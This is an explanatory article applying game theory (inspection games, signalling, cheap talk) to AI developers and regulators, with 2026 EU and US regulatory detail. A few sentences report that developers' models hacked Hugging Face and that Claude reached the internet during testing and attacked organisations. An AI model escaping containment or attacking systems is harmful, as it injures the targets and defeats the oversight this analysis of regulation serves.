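# Strategic interaction between AI developers and external overseers who observe each other's choices

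## The parties, their choices and what each can see

A *developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains and releases advanced AI models. An *overseer* is an outside body, whether a regulator, a government evaluator or a private auditor, that checks or restricts a developer. Each makes many of its decisions with the other's likely choices in mind. A developer deciding when to release a model has to consider that an overseer may inspect it, and an overseer choosing where to look has to consider that the developer may have prepared for the inspection. Each sees part of what the other does and guesses the rest. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the standard tool for analyzing such situations.

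Overseers learn much of what they know from the developers themselves. In the summer of 2026, for example, two developers disclosed attacks by their own models. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some lawmakers have built on this reliance on disclosure. Under California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

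### What each side can do

A developer's main choice is the *deployment decision*, which is whether to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. This covers use inside the company as well as public release, and a developer can use a model for its own research long before any customer hears of it. The developer also decides what to disclose. It can publish a safety framework (a document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them), issue a report on a particular model, report an incident, or stay silent where the law allows. It can combine the two choices freely, for example by releasing a model to a few customers with a long report, or by announcing a delay without giving a reason.

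Overseers differ greatly in what they can do. A regulator can request information, inspect, issue orders and impose fines. A government evaluator tests models and reports its findings, and its influence usually depends on whether someone with legal powers heeds them. New York has set up a similar body at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help the state's regulator review companies' safety frameworks. A private auditor cannot give orders, but it can withhold its approval or, if its contract permits, publish its findings. These roles can overlap. For example, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

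Of the overseers described here, the European Commission holds the strongest powers at the end of 2026. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, the Commission may demand information, evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, if there is a prima facie infringement, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The federal arrangements in the United States are largely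 voluntary. They include the White House accord of September 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Several bills in Congress would impose duties, but none has become law. Some states have gone further, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will also require independent audits, starting in 2028 according to Tam.

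A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million whatever the company's size. But the maximum is a poor guide to the fine a developer should expect, which also depends on whether the overseer can find a violation, prove it and be willing to act. All three are uncertain in the European Commission's case. In early December 2026 a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, although unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. The Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get round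 this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead.

### Who sees what

Anyone can try a released model and read a published report. Most of the facts that would explain a deployment decision are harder to find out, and so are an overseer's reasons for acting.

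| What there is to see | Public and rival developers | Overseer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and published reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full safety report on a new model | A summary at most | Where a law or code provides for it | Yes |
| Models in use only inside the company | Rarely | Summaries, or on request | Yes |
| Training dates and computing power | Rarely | On request | Yes |
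| Complete test results | Selected figures | Selected figures, more on request | Yes |
| The overseer's own tests | Only what it publishes | Yes | In part |
| The overseer's internal reasons | Rarely | Yes | The stated purpose |

Overseers have been gaining access to more of the information in the middle rows. In Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act, must give the AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The public gets only a summary, and only "as necessary", according to LexBlog. New York will require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, currently scheduled to be quarterly, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These summaries matter because internal models are the hardest thing for outsiders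 to know about.

Still, a report that a developer wrote about itself is weaker evidence than a test the overseer ran. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal means to do this. Its regulation of July 2026 allows it to request every level of access that a developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that define the model). It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the Commission does with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation demand it. A developer that could read the evaluators' queries would learn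 what they were looking for, and could prepare the next model to pass.

Developers see little of how an overseer reaches a decision. A European request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, and a request for access to a model must also give reasons. A developer that faces a fine cannot see the European Commission's internal documents. It can see the rest of the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, and then has at least 21 days to respond. Outsiders know even less, because the AI Office did not name the recipients when it sent its first requests in August 2026. Lawyers' accounts also disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

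### The terms of the theory

A *game* is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A developer deciding whether to run an expensive safety test and a regulator deciding whether to check are playing a game. A *payoff* is the total value a party places on a result. For a developer that skips the test and is not caught, the payoff is the money and weeks saved, minus any harm it later suffers from releasing a worse model. A *strategy* is a plan that covers every situation a party might face in the game. An overseer's strategy might be to inspect after every reported incident and otherwise to inspect one release in five.

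An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. For example, a developer and a regulator are in equilibrium if the developer reports every incident because silence would cost it more in fines, and the regulator keeps the fines because the reports would stop without them. An equilibrium need not be good. If a developer publishes only empty assurances and the regulator ignores whatever it publishes, that can also be an equilibrium, because the regulator would still ignore the developer if it began to write candidly.

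*Private information* is whatever one party knows and another does not, such as an unreleased model's score on a test of hacking ability. A party's *type* is a lasting trait that the others cannot see. The most important example here is whether a developer is careful or careless about safety, because that trait carries over to the next model, unlike a test score. An overseer that learned a developer's type would have some basis for predicting conduct it will never observe.

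*Compliance* means doing what a rule or promise requires, whether or not anyone is checking. *Trust* is the probability one side assigns to the other acting as promised when unobserved. For example, a regulator who thinks a developer runs its promised tests four times in five when unobserved has a trust of 0.8. Because trust is a belief, it can be higher or lower than the other side's actual rate of compliance. Some models also include users, whose trust means their decision to adopt a product.

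### Unusual decisions and their rival explanations

An *unusual decision* is a choice that the other side did not expect from past conduct or stated rules, and so must try to explain. Either side can make one. A developer might withhold a finished model, or a government might issue an order with little explanation, as happened with the export order of June 2026. Whether a decision is unusual depends on the observer. A delay that follows from a developer's published framework will not puzzle an evaluator who has seen the test results, though it may well puzzle everyone else.

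Take the developer that withholds a finished model. An outsider has at least five explanations to choose from:

- Caution: the developer found a danger in testing and does not think its safeguards are good enough.
- Incapacity: the model is a disappointment, or the company lacks the computing power to serve it to customers.
- Commercial motive: the developer gains more by keeping the model for its own use, by waiting for a better moment, or by letting a reputation for dangerous power build up demand.
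- Outside pressure: a government, an investor or a large customer asked for the delay.
- Error: someone inside misread a test, or someone outside mistook an ordinary schedule for a decision.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Caution is the most flattering of the five, so a developer has a reason to offer it whether or not it is true, and an overseer who knows this will discount it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did so in October 2026 when asked about industry warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity. She said that such statements could be part of the marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This answer is shrewd because it does not require her to know which explanation is right. If the warning is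 sincere, the model should stay off the market anyway, and if it is advertising, the rule takes away the sales it was meant to produce.

An outsider trying to tell the explanations apart would want information on the test results, the company's spare computing capacity, its business plans and its correspondence with governments. Hardly any of this is public, and an overseer can see only part of it.

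Developers likewise have to infer why an agency acts. An order may reflect real alarm, perhaps based on intelligence that the agency cannot share. The agency may also have blocked a model as a precaution because it lacks the staff to test it, yielded to political pressure, or made a mistake. Agencies often have a national motive rather than a commercial one. President Trump, for example, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An American developer that accepts this accusation will see a European investigation as a trade dispute and draw no lesson from it about its own safety practices.

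### Four kinds of evidence

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about payoffs and information. They are most useful when the result is unexpected, or when they identify the one quantity the result depends on, such as how often an inspector raises a false alarm. They cannot establish that OpenAI or the AI Office actually has the payoffs assumed.

In experiments, people play these games for real but usually small sums of money. The experimenter sets the payoffs, decides how much each player sees and changes one thing at a time, so they can tell what caused a change in behaviour. Nobody can do this with actual developers. But it is unclear how far the results apply to developers, because a student with a few dollars at stake may forgive or cheat in ways that a board with billions at stake would not.

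Cases involve actual developers and overseers with real stakes. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. It seldom establishes why, because the account often comes from an interested party and several explanations usually fit. Outsiders can also study only the incidents and delays that somebody made public, so they miss the failures that developers hide well.

Records of kept and broken promises can show how often developers did what they said, and surveys of what people say they believe can show whether the public's trust changed afterwards. Both methods produce numbers but lose detail. Researchers can only score a promise whose outcome is visible, such as a pledge to publish a report by a certain date. They mostly can't score pledges about how a company will treat a model it never releases, although compliance in the strict sense, with nobody checking, matters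 most for those pledges.

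## A single inspection: why larger penalties may not reduce violations

The inspection game is the simplest formal model of oversight. One party would gain by breaking a rule if nobody checked, and the other can check, but checking uses resources. Game theorists developed the model for arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections in the early 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, remains a standard example. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

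### The game step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the rules require an expensive safety test first. The developer can comply by running the test or violate by skipping it. The overseer decides whether to inspect without knowing what the developer has done. In the basic version an inspection always finds a violation, and finds it early enough to prevent the harm. Four quantities matter:

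- g is the developer's gain from a violation that nobody detects.
- p is the developer's net loss if the overseer catches it.
- c is what an inspection costs the overseer.
- h is the harm, as the overseer values it, from an undetected violation. It is larger than c.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, overseer −c | Developer 0, overseer 0 |
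| Developer violates | Developer −p, overseer −c | Developer g, overseer −h |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the overseer always inspects, the developer complies, and the inspections waste money. If the overseer never inspects, the developer violates, and inspecting becomes worth its cost. In the only equilibrium, called a *mixed* equilibrium, each side chooses at random between its two options, with particular probabilities.

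The inspection rate has to leave the developer indifferent, because a developer that clearly preferred one course would take it every time. If the overseer inspects with probability q, a violation earns the developer (1 − q)g − qp on average, and compliance earns 0. These are equal when

q = g / (g + p).

The violation rate has to leave the overseer indifferent too. If the developer violates with probability v, inspecting costs the overseer c, and not inspecting costs it vh on average. These are equal when

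v = c / h.

If g = 2, p = 8, c = 1 and h = 10, the overseer inspects 2/10, or 20 per cent, of releases, and the developer violates at 1/10, or 10 per cent, of them. That violation rate can mean that every developer skips the test at one release in ten, or that one developer in ten always skips it.

Suppose a legislature raises the penalty so that p = 18. The inspection rate falls to 2/20, or 10 per cent. The violation rate stays at 10 per cent, because p does not appear in c/h. The public is slightly worse off, because violations that escape inspection rise from 8 to 9 per cent of releases. The overseer's expected spending on inspections falls by 0.1 and its expected harm rises by 0.1, so their total stays at 1.

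### Why the penalty changes the overseer's behaviour

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers. He blamed the ordinary view of penalties on the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, his name for treating a reasoning opponent as part of nature. The chance of rain stays the same whether or not people go out, but police patrol less when drivers slow down. On his account, a higher fine reduces speeding at first, but the police then find fewer offenders and cut their patrols, and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for obeying the law fail in the same way.

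Tsebelis also applied the argument to regulated industries, and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspecting agency's payoffs. In the example, a tool that cut the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would halve the violation rate to 5 per cent, while no increase in p would lower it.

He had little evidence that real offenders behave this way. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. But the review could have reached the same conclusion if penalties did deter crime and the data were too poor to show it. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) is one of the later studies that tested the question in the laboratory.

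### When larger penalties do reduce violations

This result holds only if the penalty leaves a caught developer worse off than if it had complied. Below this threshold, the developer violates every time, and inspections can prevent the harm but cannot deter the violation. Raising the fine past the threshold lowers the violation rate from 100 per cent to c/h, and larger fines do not lower it further. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation may well be below the threshold for a developer that saves several weeks on a major release.

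The result also depends on every inspection costing the same. Real overseers choose how much to inspect, and the first inspections usually cost the least because they use staff who are already available. Suppose the last inspection costs 1 when the overseer inspects 20 per cent of releases, but only 0.5 when it inspects 10 per cent. Raising p from 8 to 18 still halves the inspection rate, but it also halves the violation rate, to 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. Giving the developer a continuous choice, such as how much of a test to skip, does not by itself make larger penalties reduce violations. If harm grows in proportion to the amount skipped, the overseer is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting at the same average amount of skipping.

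Many agencies can't adjust their inspection rate freely. An agency with a fixed staff may inspect 15 per cent of releases however developers behave. With p = 8, the developer's expected payoff from a violation is then 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = 0.5, so it always violates. With p = 18, the expected payoff is −1.0, so it always complies. The larger penalty prevents violations here because the agency doesn't inspect less when developers comply more. This seems a fair description of a young regulator such as the EU's AI Office, at least until its next budget, when its staffing could change.

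Even where both sides can adjust, they may never reach the equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same game inside AI training, where one model (the solver) answers questions and another (the auditor) decides whether to check the answers. It finds that stronger penalties for the solver also weaken the auditor's incentive to check, as Tsebelis would expect. But it also finds that training does not, in general, lead the two models to the mixed equilibrium. Companies and agencies learn differently from models in training, but they too adjust by trial and error, so the temporary fall in violations after a penalty rises could matter more than the equilibrium.

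Who receives the fine also matters. Avenhaus analyses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The equilibrium share of passengers who travel without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. The larger fine reduces fare-dodging because it raises the inspector's reward as well as the passenger's loss. A regulator whose fines go to the treasury gets no such reward. If the regulator in the earlier example received a bonus of 10 for every violation it caught, the violation rate would fall from 1/10 to 1/20.

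A developer's risk aversion does not change how often it commits violations. If a risk-averse developer dreads a loss of 8 as much as another developer dreads a loss of 18, half as many inspections are enough to deter it. The overseer therefore inspects it half as often, and it violates at the same rate of 10 per cent. Risk aversion in the overseer does reduce violations, because an overseer that dreads the harm will inspect at a lower suspicion of wrongdoing, but the size of the penalty still has no effect on the violation rate.

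Others have disputed the result by changing the game. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds it from mostly British research on offending and concludes that severity may reduce offending, though less surely than incentives to obey the law. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) defended his conclusion with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which each has more than two choices, so the result is not limited to two-by-two games. It is still a poor reason to oppose higher fines for AI developers, because it depends on an overseer that can freely cut its inspections, at a constant saving, as soon as developers behave better.

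### What a credible promise changes

So far the overseer has been unable to commit to an inspection rate. Suppose instead that it can announce a rate in advance and that the developer believes it. At 21 per cent, the developer's expected payoff from a violation is 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8 = −0.1, so it complies every time. The overseer inspects 21 per cent of releases and suffers no harm, so its expected cost is about 0.2, compared with 1 without the announcement. The developer is no worse off, because its average payoff is 0 in both cases.

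Maschler made this observation in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends it to a series of inspections. The overseer inspects at essentially the same rate as before, and the whole gain comes from the developer's response. The developer would be indifferent between complying and violating at an inspection rate of exactly 20 per cent, but the overseer can make complying the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often.

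Larger penalties become useful again once the overseer can commit to an inspection rate, because they reduce the inspections needed without allowing more violations. With p = 18, an announced rate just above 10 per cent is enough for full compliance, and the overseer's cost falls to about 0.1.

Tsebelis argued that it would make no difference if the police set their patrol rate first. If they patrolled above the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding, and the police would then want to patrol less. This explains well why the police would be tempted to lower the rate they had announced, but it makes the announcement ineffective only if they are free to do so.

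### Keeping the promise once everyone complies

The overseer is strongly tempted to break its promise to inspect once the promise is working. When every developer complies, each inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and prevents no violations. After years of inspections that find no violations, a finance ministry will question the spending. A developer that expects the overseer to stop inspecting will skip the test.

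Courts can do little to hold an overseer to a promised inspection rate. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, points out that a breach of a promise to act with a certain probability is particularly hard to verify. An overseer that inspects one release in five at random, as promised, will still skip six in a row about a quarter of the time. Political pressure can also lead an overseer to break its promise, while a reputation built up with many firms can help sustain it.

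Publishing the inspection rate and the method of the random draw makes the overseer's promise easier to check. If developers also know which release the overseer will inspect, they need to comply only for that one, so the overseer can make the draw after the developer has committed itself and then report the result. For the draw, von Stengel describes a roulette wheel or another device whose odds outsiders can verify. According to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), Los Angeles airport police have used a randomised schedule for road checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one to assign marshals to flights.

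An overseer also has to make its inspections last. If developers can count inspections and know that the year's budget is spent, they can violate freely until the next budget. Von Stengel works out how to ration inspections in this situation. With the payoffs used here, an overseer with one inspection for five successive releases should give each of the first four a 1 in 9 chance of being the one it inspects, and the last a 5 in 9 chance. It holds the inspection back because developers are deterred only while the inspection remains unused.

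Another remedy is to delegate inspections to people whose interests differ from the overseer's. Inspectors who earn a fee for each completed inspection will want to carry out the promised number even when they find nothing. Paying them for each violation they catch is riskier. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, finds that when the inspector can commit first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The example here suggests one way this could happen. With a bonus of 50 per catch, an overseer would do best to announce a rate just below 20 per cent, let every developer violate, and collect the bonuses. Its expected payoff would be about 1.8, compared with −0.2 under full compliance.

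Ahmadzadeh offers a different solution, in a model where a regulator sets emissions limits for a firm that may refuse them and leave the market. The regulator cannot commit to inspecting, but it can commit to setting a limit the firm would refuse if it skips an inspection it should have made. The regulator then gains nothing by skipping the inspection. A rule barring AI models from sale until the overseer has evaluated them would work in a similar way, as long as the overseer wants good models to reach the market. But the overseer would have to inspect every release the rule covers, so it would lose the saving from random inspection.

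### Where AI oversight departs from the model

An inspection of an AI model can miss a violation. With the original payoffs, if inspections catch only half of violations, the overseer has to inspect 40 per cent of releases to deter the developer, which doubles the cost of a credible commitment to inspect. If the overseer cannot commit in advance, the violation rate also doubles, to 20 per cent, because each inspection prevents half as much harm on average. If inspections catch fewer than one violation in five, no inspection rate is high enough to deter the developer. An inspection after release may also find the violation only when much of the harm is already done.

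An inspector can also wrongly accuse a developer that complied. Yan and colleagues report that most automatic alerts about suspicious access to sensitive records are false. Avenhaus studies an arms-control game in which inspections are free, so states comply if the test is good enough and never raises false alarms. If false alarms are possible, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector that expected states to comply would rather not inspect than risk a false accusation. States comply again if the inspector credibly announces how sensitive its test will be.

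The harm h is unknown, and estimates differ enormously for the most capable models. If the overseer cannot commit to an inspection rate, the violation rate depends on what it believes h to be. If it believes h is 10 when the true value is 100, developers violate at 10 per cent of releases, compared with 1 per cent if the overseer knew the true value. An overseer that can commit has less need to know h, because the inspection rate it must announce depends only on g and p. But it may not know g either. If skipping the test is worth 4 to a developer rather than 2, the necessary inspection rate is 33 per cent, and that developer will not comply if the overseer announces 21 per cent. The overseer would therefore be wise to announce a rate well above its best estimate of the one needed.

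Finally, the game requires a clear line between compliance and violation, which AI rules often lack. For example, lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers the incidents of summer 2026. If courts upheld only half of an overseer's findings, and a developer that won kept its gain, the necessary inspection rate would again be 40 per cent. Vague rules also make it harder to check whether the overseer has kept its own promise. An overseer that has promised to inspect for "adequate" safeguards can read a few documents and count that as an inspection.

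## What an unusual decision can reveal: signalling and disclosure

Even when an outsider cannot find out why a developer withheld a finished model, the news is evidence about the developer's type. Its strength depends on how much more often a careful developer would withhold a model than a careless one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far the outsider should change their mind. If p is the outsider's earlier belief that the developer is careful, and careful and careless developers delay a model with probabilities a and b, the belief after a delay is

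pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the outsider initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful developers delay 40 per cent of their models and careless ones 10 per cent. Out of 100 models from each kind of developer, 40 of the 50 delays come from careful developers. Seeing a delay therefore raises the outsider's belief that the developer is careful from 50 to 80 per cent.

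Suppose that developers also delay for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power, and that this adds 30 percentage points to both rates. Careful developers then delay 70 models in 100 and careless ones 40, so the belief rises only to 70/110, or 64 per cent. How far it rises depends on the ratio between the two rates, which has fallen from 4 to 1.75, and not on the gap between them, which is still 30 points. An overseer that could rule out the shortage, for example by checking the company's spare capacity, could justifiably return to 80 per cent.

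The starting belief matters as much as the ratio. With the original rates, an overseer that began at 20 per cent would reach only 50 per cent after the delay, while one that began at 90 per cent would reach 97 per cent. Two reasonable observers can therefore see the same delay and disagree about the company. More delays should bring their beliefs closer together, but only if the delays have separate causes. If one late data centre held up two models, the second delay adds no new evidence.

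Nobody knows the true rates for AI developers, but an overseer can still ask what would make them differ.

### When only a careful developer would delay

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can separate types that look alike. In its example, employers can see an applicant's education but not whether the applicant's work is worth 1 or 2. A given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much, in effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. If reaching the threshold costs the less productive group between 1 and 2, only the more productive group will do it. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even if it teaches nothing useful at work. Spence's condition is that the signal must cost the better type less, because otherwise either everyone sends it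 or no one does.

Suppose a delay lowers a careful developer's payoff by 2 and a careless one's by 6, and the overseer's trust is worth 4 to either. The careful developer gains 4 − 2 = 2 by delaying, and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one delays. In this *separating* equilibrium, an overseer who sees a delay becomes 100 per cent confident that the developer is careful.

A careful developer may lose less by waiting than a careless one, because it expects an early release to bring incidents and lawsuits or because it budgeted for extra testing. But a rich company can also bear a delay more easily than one that needs revenue by the end of the quarter. Spence pointed out that the cost of a signal can fall with one trait and not with another, so an overseer may interpret a delay as a sign of caution when it reflects only the developer's wealth.

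The length of the delay matters too. Suppose each month of delay lowers the careful developer's payoff by 0.5 and the careless one's by 1.5, so the losses of 2 and 6 correspond to a four-month delay. To gain trust, the careless developer would wait at most about 2.7 months, and the careful one up to eight. An overseer that expects careful developers to wait three months will therefore find its belief confirmed, and so will one that expects six. The overseer that expects six months learns nothing more, but every careful developer loses another 1.5. Spence found the same waste in his job-market model, where raising the threshold hurt the productive group and helped nobody.

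Publicity can make a delay uninformative. Suppose a delay also gives either type of developer a benefit of 3, through press attention or a higher share price. The careful developer then gains 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 from delaying, and the careless one gains 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. Both delay, so the equilibrium is *pooling* and the delay doesn't reveal which type a developer is. TPI Media Group raised the publicity motive when Anthropic postponed its Claude Mythos model in 2026, noting that awe of the company's technology is good for its business.

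The pooling result assumes that the overseer still trusts a developer it considers equally likely to be careful or careless. An overseer that knows about the publicity might not. Suppose instead that the value of trust rises from 0 to 4 in proportion to the overseer's belief that the developer is careful. If everyone delayed, that belief would stay at 50 per cent and a careless developer would earn 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, so some careless developers would stop delaying. In equilibrium, every careful developer and one in three careless developers delay, and a delay raises the overseer's belief to 75 per cent. A delay is therefore still informative, though less so than it would be without publicity.

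### Statements, promises and money already spent

A developer that delays a model can also say that it did so for safety. Game theorists call such a statement *cheap talk* if the developer gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce or verify it. Cheap talk can still carry some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different actions. They found that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in.

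Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The overseer wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points lighter. In the most informative equilibrium, the developer says only "low" (below 70) or "high" (above 70), and the overseer sets restrictions at the average of that range, 35 or 85. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one report to the other. The overseer could not believe a more exact figure, because the developer would always understate the danger. If the two sides differed by 5 points, the developer could credibly report three grades of danger, and if they differed by 25 or more, the developer could convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel's more general finding is that communication is more informative when preferences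 are more alike.

A small penalty for false statements has little effect. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) models a sender who can combine messages that carry no penalty with messages that are penalised when false. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, where no message carries a penalty.

To be more convincing, a developer has to put something at stake. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for governments to do this in a crisis. A government *sinks costs* when it takes a loss that it bears whatever happens next, and it *ties its hands* when it arranges to take a loss only if it later backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these definitions combine two separate questions, when the sender takes the loss and whether the loss depends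 on its later conduct. Separating them allows for two more mechanisms.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: building a test laboratory | Reducible costs: buying safety equipment that pays for itself only if the developer runs the promised tests |
| Paid later | Installment costs: years of fees for outside verification | Tied hands: a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

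Tying hands can secure a developer's compliance without revealing its type, unlike a delay that serves as a signal in Spence's sense. If breaking a promise would lose a developer 5 in reputation and gain it 2, even a careless developer keeps the promise. Compliance may be all the overseer needs. But the promise holds only while the gain from breaking it is smaller than the loss. Once releasing a model is worth 20, a reputational loss of 5 will not prevent the release.

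Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they doubt that ordinary public promises would be enough when the gains from breaking them might be enormous. They add a *type shift* problem, in which the people in charge change and so do their aims. Both problems apply to companies. If an overseer is 80 per cent sure that a developer is careful, but sees a one in four chance that a new board would make a careful company careless, it should be only 60 per cent sure that the developer will be careful next year. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make the feared action difficult or impossible, whatever anyone intends.

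Quek tested whether people respond to the four kinds of cost. In 2017 he told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over territory, and varied the cost of its signal between 0, 2 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low, while sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only when they were high. This gives developers some reason to prefer spending that makes a promise cheaper to keep. But the participants were judging an imaginary war threat and were told the exact cost, which an overseer almost never knows.

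Other evidence suggests that costly signals can fail to influence the people who receive them. Quek describes an earlier experiment in which players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. Yet receivers backed down equally often with or without it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports that political leaders judging an adversary's intentions sometimes ignore costly signals and focus more on vivid, personal information. A developer could therefore spend a great deal on a signal and find that a regulator was more influenced by meeting its chief executive.

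### Two AI companies and their signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its installment costs include long-term verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres, and its reducible costs include investment in interpretable models. CSET defines a costly signal more loosely than Spence did, as one whose sender will lose something if it breaks its word. A signal can meet that definition and still fail to separate careful developers from careless ones, if both are equally willing to accept the loss.

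The report covers military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies. Its company examples are the *system card* that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET judged that researchers received the system card well, but that it did less for OpenAI's wider reputation for safety because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a model its customers already used. Its success led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, though she wrote it in her role at CSET.

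CSET viewed Anthropic's delay more favourably, as an installment cost paid in lost future revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to NDTV. He also said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

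The strength of the signal depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, when few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become, rather than on how large the loss looks now. A company that gives up something it thinks is worth little reveals little about itself, even if what it gave up later turns out to be worth billions. Amodei also benefits if people believe the flattering explanation. The delay is still better evidence than a statement of principles would have been, because Anthropic did give up a chance to be first.

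CSET warns that some signals are unintentional, as the ChatGPT case illustrates, and that officials may misinterpret signals when they lack the context to assess a technology. Companies and governments may also think about costs differently, so a regulator could see a delayed product as a great sacrifice when the company saw it as a routine change of schedule. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that how and through which channel a capability is revealed matters, as well as whether it is revealed, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

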